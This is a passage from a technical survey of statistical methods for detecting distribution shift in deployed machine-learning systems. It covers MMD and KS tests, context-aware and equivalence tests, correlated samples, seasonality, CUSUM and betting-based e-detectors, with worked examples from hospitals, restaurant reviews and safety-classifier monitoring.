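The choice of encoder mattered less. Across five sentence encoders, the test detected a 10% share of changed inputs 91% to 100% of the time and a 5% share 52% to 72% of the time, so a better encoder helps more when fewer inputs have changed.

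The researchers also mixed copying queries into the reference sample, as could happen if a copier had been active for months before monitoring began:

| Copying queries in the reference sample | Ordinary windows flagged | Windows with 5% copying queries flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

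The detector almost never raises an alarm when a window has the same share of copying queries as the reference sample, because the two distributions match. It instead flags ordinary windows, which differ from the reference sample. Similarly, if a hospital collected its reference images while a scanner was faulty, images from the repaired scanner would trigger the alarm.

Detection rates may be lower on real traffic, because many of the ordinary and copying queries came from different public datasets, with different subjects and styles. The MMD also does not measure motive, so queries from a group of medical students preparing for an exam might look much like queries from someone copying the model's medical knowledge.

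### Replacing the encoder

A two-sample test on embeddings is valid only if the same encoder processed both samples. Suppose a team stores the embeddings of its reference inputs, deletes the inputs, and later upgrades the encoder. The next test will compare reference embeddings from the old encoder with embeddings of new inputs from the upgraded one, and it will almost certainly raise an alarm even if the inputs have not changed.

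Sometimes the mistake is obvious because the embeddings have different lengths. The five encoders that Muthyala and colleagues tested produce embeddings ranging from 512 to 4,096 numbers. But two encoders can be incompatible even when their embeddings have the same length. For example, a new version might produce the same embeddings as the old one, except with the first two numbers swapped. The new version would be just as good, because the distances between its embeddings would be the same as before. But if the first number used to average 5 and the second 0, a comparison with the stored embeddings would show a large shift in both.

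Anything the team has fitted to the old embeddings also stops working, including principal components, kernel widths, alarm thresholds and trained classifiers. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a classifier that uses a language model's embeddings to detect toxic comments. After they added random noise to the embeddings, the classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team that monitored confidence alone could have underestimated the damage.

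The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.028 in each number, but over 896 numbers this adds up to a length of about 0.84, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. The experiment did not use real model updates, which may move embeddings in a more orderly way, but it still supports the advice of Sahoo and colleagues to retrain such classifiers whenever the underlying model changes.

The safest approach is to keep the original reference inputs so that, when the encoder changes, the team can embed both samples with the new version, refit the components and kernel widths, and calculate a new threshold. An encoder hosted by another company may change without notice, so the team can send it the same hundred inputs every day. If their embeddings change by more than rounding error, the encoder or its settings have changed.

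Privacy rules may require a hospital to delete its reference images. If so, it needs to run the old and new encoders side by side until it has collected a new reference sample. Meanwhile, it should keep testing with the old encoder, because otherwise a shift could enter the new reference sample unnoticed.

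## Separating expected variation from a new shift, 2022 to 2026

The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that P and Q are exactly equal, which is almost never true of real inputs. This hardly matters with small samples, because the test cannot detect trivial differences. But with 100,000 inputs in each sample, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the samples' cumulative distributions differ by about 0.006 at any point. If the share of patients over 60 rises from 50% to 51%, the test will almost certainly raise an alarm, which will probably not be useful.

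Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) dropped p-values for this reason in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*. They monitored 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital with a score that combines distances for the images, the patient records and the model's outputs. At their chosen cut-off, the score would have raised no false alarms before the pandemic, and it rose sharply in March 2020. But a high score did not reliably indicate worse performance. While it was high, the model became worse at detecting enlarged hearts and better at detecting lung opacity.

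A cut-off on a distance ignores small differences of every kind. Other methods let the team specify which differences are acceptable.

### Allowing for a change in context

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a camera that works day and night. A batch from one night contains no daylight images, so an ordinary test against a reference sample from all hours would raise an alarm every night. Their method lets the user name a **context**, such as the time of day or the mix of patients, whose distribution may change. It then compares recent inputs only with reference inputs that have a similar context:

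statistic = average, over the deployment contexts c, of MMD²(reference inputs at c, deployment inputs at c)

Suppose the squared MMD is 0.002 between the old and new daytime images and 0.010 between the old and new night images. If 70% of the recent images were taken at night, the statistic is 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.7 × 0.010 = 0.0076. For a continuous context such as temperature, few inputs share exactly the same value, so a second kernel gives more weight to inputs with similar contexts.

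The usual permutation test would not work here, because it would put daytime images into the deployment group. Cobb and Van Looveren reshuffle the labels differently:

1. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that an input belongs to the deployment sample.
2. Relabel every input at random with that probability.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat many times.
4. Take the share of relabellings with a larger statistic than the original as the p-value.

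If the reference sample has 500 daytime and 500 night images and the recent sample has 200 night images, the probability that an image came from deployment is 0 for a daytime image and 200/700, or 0.29, for a night image. Each reshuffle labels about 200 of the 700 night images "deployment" and all the daytime images "reference." The false-alarm rate is only as accurate as the classifier's estimates of these probabilities. If the context has only a few categories, a team can instead shuffle within each one and keep the exact guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

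In one experiment, Cobb and Van Looveren sorted ImageNet photographs into six broad classes and used a model's predictions as the context. They first drew deployment batches from only some of the predicted classes, a change the context-aware test should ignore. Its false-alarm rate stayed correct, but the rate of a simpler method, which picks reference photographs with matching predictions and runs an ordinary MMD test, did not. They then changed the kinds of object within some classes. The context-aware test had more power than the ordinary MMD test when one or two classes had changed, and about the same power when three or more had changed.

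The reference sample must include every context that occurs in deployment. If it has no night images, the method has nothing to compare new night images with. The user must also choose the context carefully, because the test does not detect harm caused by a change in context. In the earlier example of a hospital whose patients become older, a test with age as its context would raise no alarm, even if the model does worse on elderly patients.

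### Testing whether a difference is small enough

An ordinary two-sample test can't show that the inputs are unchanged. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) instead tests the null hypothesis that the MMD between P and Q is at least θ, a tolerance that the user sets. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the MMD is smaller than θ.

The test relies on the triangle inequality, which holds for the MMD because it is a distance:

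true MMD ≤ observed MMD + error of the reference sample + error of the deployment sample

Each error is the MMD between a sample and the distribution it came from. Nobody can observe these errors, so the test estimates them with a bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and computes the MMD between the two. It repeats this many times for both samples and sets η to the 95th percentile of the summed errors. The test treats the samples as equivalent if the observed MMD plus η is less than θ.

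In large samples, the chance of wrongly concluding equivalence is at most 5% when the true MMD is θ or more. If the true MMD is below θ, the chance of correctly concluding equivalence approaches 100% as the samples grow. Liu and Gandy also tried replacing the bootstrap with a normal approximation. This version had more power, but it declared equivalence too often when they mixed images of the digit 3 into a sample of 1s.

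To set the tolerance, Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest θ that gives the test a certain power, such as 80%, when nothing has changed. This θ is η plus the 80th percentile of the summed errors. For one standard normal feature and a kernel with σ = 1, the rule gives roughly these values:

| Inputs per sample | η | Tolerance θ | Shift in the mean that produces an MMD of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
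| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 standard deviations |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.024 standard deviations |

The rule gives the smallest difference that the data can rule out, regardless of how much change the model can withstand. With 100,000 inputs, the tolerance θ is again so strict that harmless differences would exceed it. A monitoring team would do better to base θ on past variation, such as the MMD between earlier months in which the model worked well. The team would have to recalculate θ whenever the kernel changed.

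Failing to show equivalence is not a reason for an alarm either. Liu and Gandy describe a related family of *robust* tests, which take a difference of at most θ as the null hypothesis. By the same triangle inequality, such a test can raise an alarm when the observed MMD exceeds θ + η. With 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of 0.11, a team could run both tests:

| Observed MMD | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | The difference is within the tolerance |
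| 0.05 to 0.17 | There is too little data to decide |
| Above 0.17 | The difference exceeds the tolerance |

### Counting only outlying cases

Some shifts make inputs easier for a model to handle. If a hospital replaces an old scanner and blurred images disappear, an ordinary two-sample test raises an alarm even though the inputs have improved. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposed **D-SOS**, a one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantially worse than the reference sample.

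D-SOS first reduces each input to an outlier score, which is higher for more unusual inputs. It then compares the share of each sample that exceeds a threshold, at many thresholds, and gives the highest ones the most weight. A permutation test supplies the p-value. Suppose the shares are:

| Threshold | Reference | New sample A | New sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Medium | 5% | 8% | 2% |
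| High | 1% | 3% | 0.2% |

With enough data, a KS test on the scores would flag both new samples, but D-SOS would flag only A.

The score determines what counts as worse. A general outlier score would miss the hospital whose patients become older, so Kamulete also allows scores that stand in for the model's performance, such as its uncertainty about each input. Such a score would also ignore changes in an image's features that don't affect the model's outputs.

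*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. These predictions were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, after a shift, usually no more than a quarter of the inputs flagged as likely errors were flagged wrongly. The method found between 40% and 90% of the inputs with large errors.

### Several images from each patient

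All of these tests need a valid false-alarm rate, and the ordinary permutation test provides one only if the inputs are exchangeable. Images of the same patient are not exchangeable, because they resemble each other more than images of different patients do.

Suppose a clinic takes four images of every patient and tests for a change in average brightness between two samples with no patients in common. Nothing has changed between the samples. Half of the variance in brightness is between patients and half is between images of the same patient, so two images of one patient have a correlation of 0.5.

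1. If all the images were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a certain standard deviation. Shuffling single images produces differences with about this standard deviation, because it separates each patient's images.
2. The true variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is their correlation. Here the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5, so the true standard deviation is 1.58 times as large.
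3. A 5% test raises an alarm at 1.96 of the shuffled standard deviations, which is only 1.24 of the true ones.
4. A normal variable exceeds 1.24 standard deviations in either direction 22% of the time.

The clinic would therefore get a false alarm from about one test in five. The rate depends on the number of images per patient and how similar they are:

| Images per patient | False alarms, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, correlation 0.9 |
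|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | 22% | 31% |
| 10 | 40% | 52% |

Adding more patients does not lower these rates, because the true and the shuffled standard deviations shrink together.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example that tests whether two rats, each measured ten times, come from a population with a mean of 50. The p-value is 0.00000027 when the 20 measurements are treated as independent, but 0.287 when the test uses one average per rat.

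The remedy is to shuffle each patient's images together instead of shuffling single images. If some patients appear in both samples, the simplest solution is to keep one randomly chosen image from each patient. The 500 images from 125 patients in this example provide only about as much information as 200 independent images.

### Neighbouring video frames

Video has the same problem, but without clear groups to shuffle, because each frame resembles the ones just before it. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by 10% with each additional frame between them, an average over 1,000 frames is about as uncertain as an average over 53 independent images.

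Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, applied the MMD permutation test to artificial sounds that had the same pitch and changed slowly over time. At the 5% level, the test raised a false alarm in at least 96% of trials, and larger samples did not help. Their alternative, the **wild bootstrap**, multiplies the terms of the MMD by random weights that also change slowly over time. This reduced the false-alarm rate to 14.5% with the smallest samples and 11.4% with the largest, still more than twice the nominal 5% rate.

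A simpler remedy is to cut the recording into blocks and shuffle those. *DOMIC* (2026), which tests for changes in the relationship between variables, tried this on series in which each value depends partly on the previous one. Shuffling single time points gave false alarms in 24.5% of trials, while shuffling blocks gave them in 3.5% to 5%.

The blocks must be long enough that neighbouring blocks are nearly independent, but longer blocks leave fewer ways to shuffle the data. With only three blocks in each sample, a test at the 5% level could never raise an alarm, as in the six-value example at the start. A team with one long video from each week needs to collect more videos rather than record at a higher frame rate.

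### Seasons and the choice of reference period

Shuffling blocks doesn't account for seasons. If the reference sample comes from summer and the deployment sample from winter, their distributions differ, and the alarm is correct but unhelpful. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, discusses a similar case, in which researchers recorded which of 96 people at MIT were near each other on each of 232 days. The largest change came in December 2004, during the week of final exams. Song notes that judging how surprising that change was requires a model of ordinary variation between days, including any weekly pattern.

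The reference sample should therefore cover at least one full cycle, which means a week for a service with quiet weekends and a year for a hospital with a flu season. Even then, a test that compares each batch with the whole year could still raise an alarm every winter. Suppose flu patients account for 10% of a hospital's X-rays in the three winter months and 2% in the rest of the year, so the yearly average is 4%. A January batch of 1,000 X-rays will include about 100 from flu patients, compared with 40 in a batch with the yearly mix.

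Comparing January with the previous January avoids this, as does a context-aware test that uses the time of year as its context. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) tested the year-over-year comparison on simulated customers, using rules that flag a drop in activity. When the seasonal peak gradually moved by four months, comparing adjacent periods gave false flags 28.7% of the time, versus 0.2% for comparing with the same period a year earlier.

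The year-old baseline makes some real declines harder to detect. When activity also grew by 1% a month, that baseline was too low, and comparisons with it detected 70% of real declines, compared with 86% for adjacent periods. A single earlier January also can't show how much Januaries normally vary. Thousands of X-rays from one winter are still only one block, so a hospital needs several years of data to learn whether an unusual winter is outside the normal range.

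## Testing a continuous stream, 2021 to 2026

A permutation test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team fixes the sample size in advance and runs the test once. Monitoring has no planned end, so most teams repeat the test. If a team runs a 5% test on each day's inputs and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Repeating a test as data accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm, even if each test uses all the data so far. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) describes a drug trial that finds no effect with 100 participants and runs the test again a month later, once it has 200. If the drug is useless, the chance that a standard two-sided test finds an effect at least once is about 8%. With 50 equally spaced tests, the chance is about 32%, and it keeps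 rising with more tests.

A team that plans exactly 100 daily tests could use the Bonferroni correction and run each one at the 0.05% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 100 tests at or below 5%. By the earlier formula for the linear kernel, each test would then need about 66% more inputs to have the same power, and the guarantee would not cover tests after day 100.

### Average run length and detection delay

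Methods for continuous streams usually replace the significance level with the **average run length (ARL)**, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. The daily test has an ARL of 20 days. The **detection delay** is the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

A test with an average run length of 1,000 can raise a false alarm before the 1,000th input. If every input has the same chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 9.5% within the first 100 inputs and 63% within the first 1,000.

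The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, shows how run length and delay are related. For each input, it computes the logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the old one. It adds these values up, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If a normal feature with variance 1 shifts from mean 0 to mean 1, each input x adds x − 0.5, which is negative on average before the change and positive after.

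| Threshold | Average run length | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 930 | about 10 |
| 7 | about 7,000 | about 14 |

Allowing a detection delay of four more inputs makes false alarms more than seven times rarer. No other method has a better trade-off between delay and false alarms when both distributions are known, but a monitoring team rarely knows the new distribution.

### Kernel change detectors

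*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) replaced the density ratio with a comparison based on the MMD. The detector compares incoming inputs with samples from a reference distribution, so it needs plenty of reference data but no knowledge of the new distribution.

Li and colleagues had already proposed a detector that compares blocks of inputs, in *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (2015). It computes the squared MMD between the latest block, such as the last 50 inputs, and each of several reference blocks of the same size. It then averages the results and divides the average by its expected standard deviation when nothing has changed. The latest block moves forward by one input each time a new one arrives.

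The main advantage is a formula for the threshold, which saves the team from running long simulations. For a block of B inputs and a threshold b:

ARL ≈ (e^(b²/2) / b) × √(2π) × B(B − 1) / ((2B − 1) × ν)

Here ν is a correction between 0 and 1 that depends on b and B. With blocks of 50, a threshold of 3 gives an average run length of about 3,100 inputs, and a threshold of 4 gives about 91,000. The real run lengths may be shorter, because the formula assumes the statistic is roughly normal, and MMD estimates are large more often than they would be under a normal distribution. In tests with ten-dimensional normal data, *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm* (2024) found that the method was fairly quick to detect changes that statistics based on a specific model of the data could miss.

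A fixed block size is a compromise. A longer block contains more evidence of a small change, but it is slower to detect a large one because old inputs dilute the new ones. The online kernel CUSUM, which *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) lists among recent kernel methods, computes the block statistic for many block sizes at once and uses the largest value.

In 2021, Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise instead set the threshold by simulating many unchanged streams from the reference data. For an average run length of 1,000, they set the threshold at each step so that 0.1% of the streams that have not yet raised an alarm raise one at that step. The chance of a false alarm is then about the same at every step. Alibi Detect includes detectors of this kind, and the user enters the desired average run length. The reference sample has to be large enough for the simulated streams to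 resemble real ones.

### Testing by betting

A betting test treats monitoring as a game against the null hypothesis. The player starts with a wealth of 1 and gets richer only by predicting how new inputs will differ from reference inputs. Shekhar and Ramdas developed a kernel version of this test in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Use past data to choose a witness function f that seems to be higher for new inputs than for reference inputs.
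2. Use past data to choose a bet λ, a number from 0 to just below 1.
3. Observe the next input x and a fresh reference input y. The payoff is f(x) − f(y), with f scaled so that the payoff lies between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × payoff.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the significance level. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

If the payoff is 0.4 every time and the bet is 0.5, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per input. It is 18.5 after 16 inputs and 22.2 after 17, so the alarm comes at the 17th input. At the 1% level, the threshold is 100 and the alarm comes at the 26th.

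If nothing has changed, x and y come from the same distribution, so the payoff is zero on average and the expected wealth stays at 1. Wealth is therefore an **e-value**, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If wealth had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a player who stopped at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, and this bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds even if the monitor runs forever.

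The player may change the witness function and the bet after every input, as long as both depend only on past inputs. But each payoff must be fair given those past inputs, so strongly correlated inputs such as neighbouring video frames break the guarantee.

### Choosing the witness function and the bet

Real payoffs vary, and a bet that is too large can reduce the wealth even when the predictions are good. If the payoff is either 0.4 or −0.4, a bet of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss, so a win and a loss together leave 96% of the original wealth.

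| Share of wins | Bet of 0.25 | Bet of 0.5 | Bet close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | alarm after about 600 inputs | no progress | wealth shrinks |
| 70% | alarm after about 85 inputs | alarm after about 50 inputs | alarm after about 36 inputs |

Shekhar and Ramdas adjust the witness function and the bet gradually, using algorithms designed to work even when an opponent chooses the data. Xu and colleagues argue that this is too cautious for independent inputs. In their experiments, a test using the ordinary MMD witness function, recomputed from all earlier data, had clearly more power.

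Xu and colleagues also changed how the player chooses the bet. A common method picks the bet that would have earned the most so far, but this gives early, poorly trained witness functions as much influence as recent ones. They leave out one past pair at a time, recompute the witness function from the others, and record its payoff on the missing pair. They then choose the bet that works best for these payoffs. Combined with a limit on early bets, this method raised power by more than five percentage points on some problems. Their tests included CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1 and simulated recordings from a rat's brain.

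The witness function can also come from a classifier, as in the classifier tests on fixed samples. In 2023, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed betting on whether a model that keeps learning can tell which distribution each input came from. If the model is right 60% of the time, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 1.2 for a correct answer and by 0.8 for a wrong one, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 inputs. The method suits images, for which a good kernel is hard to choose. Pandeva and colleagues train a neural network on earlier batches, calculate the evidence from the next batch, and multiply the results across batches, which avoids retraining after every input.

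### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

A test that starts long before the change may have little wealth left when the change comes. With a fixed bet of 0.5 and equal numbers of 0.4 and −0.4 payoffs, the wealth after 1,000 ordinary inputs is about one billionth. Even if it then grew by a factor of 1.2 per input, it would take about 112 inputs to return to 1. A player who lowers the bet when there is no sign of a change loses less wealth, but still loses some before the change comes.

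An **e-detector** avoids this by starting a new game with a stake of 1 at every input. The usual version adds up the wealth of all the games. If every game uses the same bet and payoff, the total M is easy to update:

new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λ × payoff)

After t inputs, the player has invested t in total. In fair games, the expected total wealth cannot exceed the expected investment. The total wealth is at least 1/α when an alarm occurs, so the average time to a false alarm is also at least 1/α.

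| | Single betting test | E-detector |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee with a threshold of 20 | at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | at least 20 inputs before a false alarm, on average |
| Guarantee with a threshold of 1,000 | at most a 0.1% chance | at least 1,000 inputs |
| After a long stable period | wealth may be very low | new games start with full stakes |

A team that confused the two guarantees could set a threshold of 20 on an e-detector and get a false alarm every few dozen inputs. The e-detector is usually better for a service that runs for years, since engineers can investigate a false alarm and restart the monitor. The single betting test suits a limited question, such as whether last night's software update changed the inputs.

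### Betting with 30 reference inputs

The kernel betting test needs a fresh reference input for every new input. A hospital that has just installed an AI system may have only a few dozen inputs from before any change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced an e-detector that reuses one small calibration set. Its payoff is the witness function's value at the new input minus the function's average over the calibration set.

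This average is only an estimate, so the game is not exactly fair. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as the calibration set grows, provided that the inputs are independent and the player never uses the calibration set to choose the witness function. For any particular calibration set size, such as 30, the evidence comes from simulations.

They simulated unchanged streams with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 inputs. The average run length exceeded its target in every setting except a calibration set of 10 with a target of 10,000. With 30 calibration inputs and a target of 300, the alarm times were distributed much as they would be if the true average were known.

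The average run length can be good even if an unlucky calibration set causes early false alarms. In one simulation, the witness function was fixed and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the mean of 30 scores is typically off by 0.04. If the mean is too low by that much, every payoff is slightly too high. With the researchers' bet of 0.5, a rough calculation suggests that a detector with a target run length of 10,000 would raise a false alarm after a few hundred inputs. About one calibration set in six would be at least this far off in the harmful direction, while errors in the other direction produce very long runs that raise the average. A witness function that keeps changing should be less affected, because its errors are not always in the same direction. Still, a team that wants a run length in the thousands should collect more than 30 reference inputs.

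### Restaurant reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues compared several ways to choose the witness function. The embedding detector finds the point in the stream where the average embedding seems to have changed most, labels each input as before or after that point, and trains a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. It repeats this as new inputs arrive.

The concept detector uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to look for changes that people can understand:

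1. The model lists key phrases for each input.
2. A clustering program groups the phrases into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most.
3. The model turns these topics into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere.
4. The model answers each question for every past input, and the detector keeps up to four questions whose answers changed.

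A third detector, the ensemble, averages the wealth of the other two, which preserves the guarantee. The team compared these detectors with fixed monitors, each tracking one direction or distance chosen in advance.

| Stream | Change | Fastest detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | share mentioning ambience rises from 52% to 88% | concepts, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | share with yellow bills rises from 17% to 64% | ensemble, then concepts |
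| Bird photographs | share with white crowns rises from 30% to 95% | ensemble, then concepts |
| Clinical notes | the AI that drafts the notes receives an update | embeddings and ensemble |

The researchers gave one of the fixed monitors the true change in advance, as an embedding of a written description. It was slow to detect the change in the restaurant reviews, so a correct description can still give a poor direction in embedding space.

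The clinical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who use an AI system to draft notes from their appointments. The vendor updated the system on 25 February 2026 without giving details. Zhou and colleagues used 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. Each input consisted of the differences between the AI's draft and the note that the doctor signed, so a change in the inputs could come from the AI or from the doctors' editing habits.

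The update made the drafts more concise and changed their structure. Embeddings did better than a few yes-or-no questions, probably because many aspects of the edits changed at once. Concepts did better on the reviews because only one nameable property had changed. The ensemble is the better choice for a team that does not know which kind of change to expect, because it ranked first or second on the reviews, birds and notes.

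The concept detector was still useful at UCSF because it helped explain the alarm. The average share of "yes" answers to its questions about unneeded content in the drafts fell from 79% to 60% after the update. The hospital's AI operations team found this more useful than an alarm from embeddings, and many rheumatologists had noticed better structure and less unnecessary text. But a concept can change along with the real cause without being the cause, so someone still has to check.

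The concept detector cost about $1.60 to $14 per stream in model fees. Its guarantee also requires the language model to answer questions the same way throughout, so an unannounced update to that model could cause a false alarm. In all the experiments, the change came soon after betting began. The review and bird streams had 50 ordinary inputs, and the detectors placed no bets on the first 30. The results therefore do not show how well the detectors work after months of stable inputs.

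### Ranks against a reused reference sample

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, September 2026) introduced a way to reuse a reference sample with an exact guarantee. The method uses one number per input, such as a classifier's uncertainty, and records only how each new value ranks among the reference values.

Three reference values divide the number line into four intervals. If nothing has changed, the first new value has a 1/4 chance of landing in each. Suppose it lands in the highest. That interval is now more likely to be one that catches many values, so the next value has a 2/5 chance of landing there and a 1/5 chance for each of the others. In general, with n reference values, the chance that input t lands in a given interval is:

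(1 + number of earlier inputs in that interval) / (n + t)

A test that kept using 1/4 would count a run of values in one wide interval as evidence of a change, so Kuang and Xia calculate fair payoffs from the correct chances. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5% for a reference sample of any size, provided all the inputs are independent.

The player must decide in advance what kind of change to bet on. One version of the bet scores high and low ranks in opposite directions and detects a shift up or down. Another compares the extremes with the middle and detects a change in spread. When the spread of a normal distribution rose by half, the first version had almost no power after 1,000 inputs, while the second almost always raised an alarm. Splitting the wealth equally between the two also detected the change.

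They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with strong corruptions such as blur or noise. The table gives the number of corrupted images that each method needed to detect 80% of the changes:

| Reference images | Ranks, up or down | Ranks, portfolio | Older method with a growing reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 |

The older method adds each new input to its reference sample, so changed inputs soon make later ones look normal. Keeping the reference sample fixed reduces this effect but does not remove it. The calculated chances still gradually adapt to the new inputs, so the average payoff after a change is proportional to (n + 1)/(n + t), where n is the number of reference inputs and t is the input's position in the stream. With 50 reference inputs, the payoff at input 500 is about 9% of its original size, so a small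 reference sample works poorly for long monitoring.

Kuang and Xia also prove an upper limit on the power of any test that has this guarantee and makes no assumptions about the distribution. If the mean of a normal feature with variance 1 shifts by μ, a test at the 5% level with n reference inputs has power of at most Φ(√n × μ − 1.645), even with an endless stream. With 20 reference inputs and a shift of half a standard deviation, the limit is 72%. The limit remains because an endless stream is enough to determine the new distribution exactly but provides no further information about the old one.

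### A betting test against a sliding KS test

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared a betting test with a simpler monitor on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts to language models. The simpler monitor runs a KS test on each classifier's most recent 100 scores. The streams began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to altered prompts, most of them harmful.

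An earlier version of the study had found an advantage for the betting test when only some of the later prompts were altered. But the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the KS test only 100. When Leong gave both tests the same 500 scores, the advantage disappeared:

| Altered prompts after the change | KS test, average delay | Betting test, average delay |
|---|---|---|
| All, four classifiers and three types of change | 27.5 prompts | 35.7 prompts |
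| 30%, introduced gradually, one classifier | 71.5 prompts | 122.6 prompts |

In the first comparison, the KS test was faster in 8 of the 12 combinations of classifier and change. The size of the reference sample mattered more than the choice of test. In the 30% condition, the KS test detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500.

The KS test is faster, but its guarantee is weaker. Leong set its threshold using 50 simulated streams of at most 500 prompts, so the false-alarm rate applies only to streams of about that length with similar prompts. When the harmless prompts came from a wider range of sources, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

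The betting test's guarantee was also only approximate, because Leong estimated the reference mean from the 500 scores. In simulated streams of 500 prompts, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true mean and up to 4.5% with an estimated one. The rate with an estimated mean would probably keep rising in longer streams, because an error in the mean biases every bet in the same direction.

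A sliding window also discards old evidence. In a separate simulation, Leong altered a constant share of the prompts. With 12% altered, CUSUM detected every change after an average of 88 prompts, while the KS test detected 55% and took 1,421. CUSUM could detect a 4% share after about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless prompts is uncertain, because two runs of the same experiment gave about 7% and nearly 100%.

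### The cost of validity in delay

If a classifier is right 60% of the time, a single accuracy test at the 5% level needs about 150 held-out inputs for 80% power. The betting test needs about 220 for the same power, even with the best bet from the start. It needs the extra 70 because its guarantee must hold even when the result is checked after every input, without limit. Learning the witness function and the bet delays detection further.

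The betting test can also be faster, because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the classifier is right 75% of the time, the wealth reaches 20 after about 23 inputs, while a team that planned a single test on 150 inputs would still be collecting data.

With e-detectors, a longer average run length adds little delay when the change is strong. If each payoff after the change multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and the total starts from zero, the delay is 29 inputs for an average run length of at least 1,000 inputs and 41 for one of at least 10,000. After a weaker change, where the wealth grows by only 1% per input, the same tenfold increase adds about 230 inputs.

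*Boot-AVT* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the full MMD after each new pair of inputs instead of betting. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm by adding to the threshold a term that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, and it estimates the rest of the threshold by resampling. The guarantee is approximate and improves with the amount of data collected before the first test, so a team that wants to check from the first few inputs is better off with a betting test.
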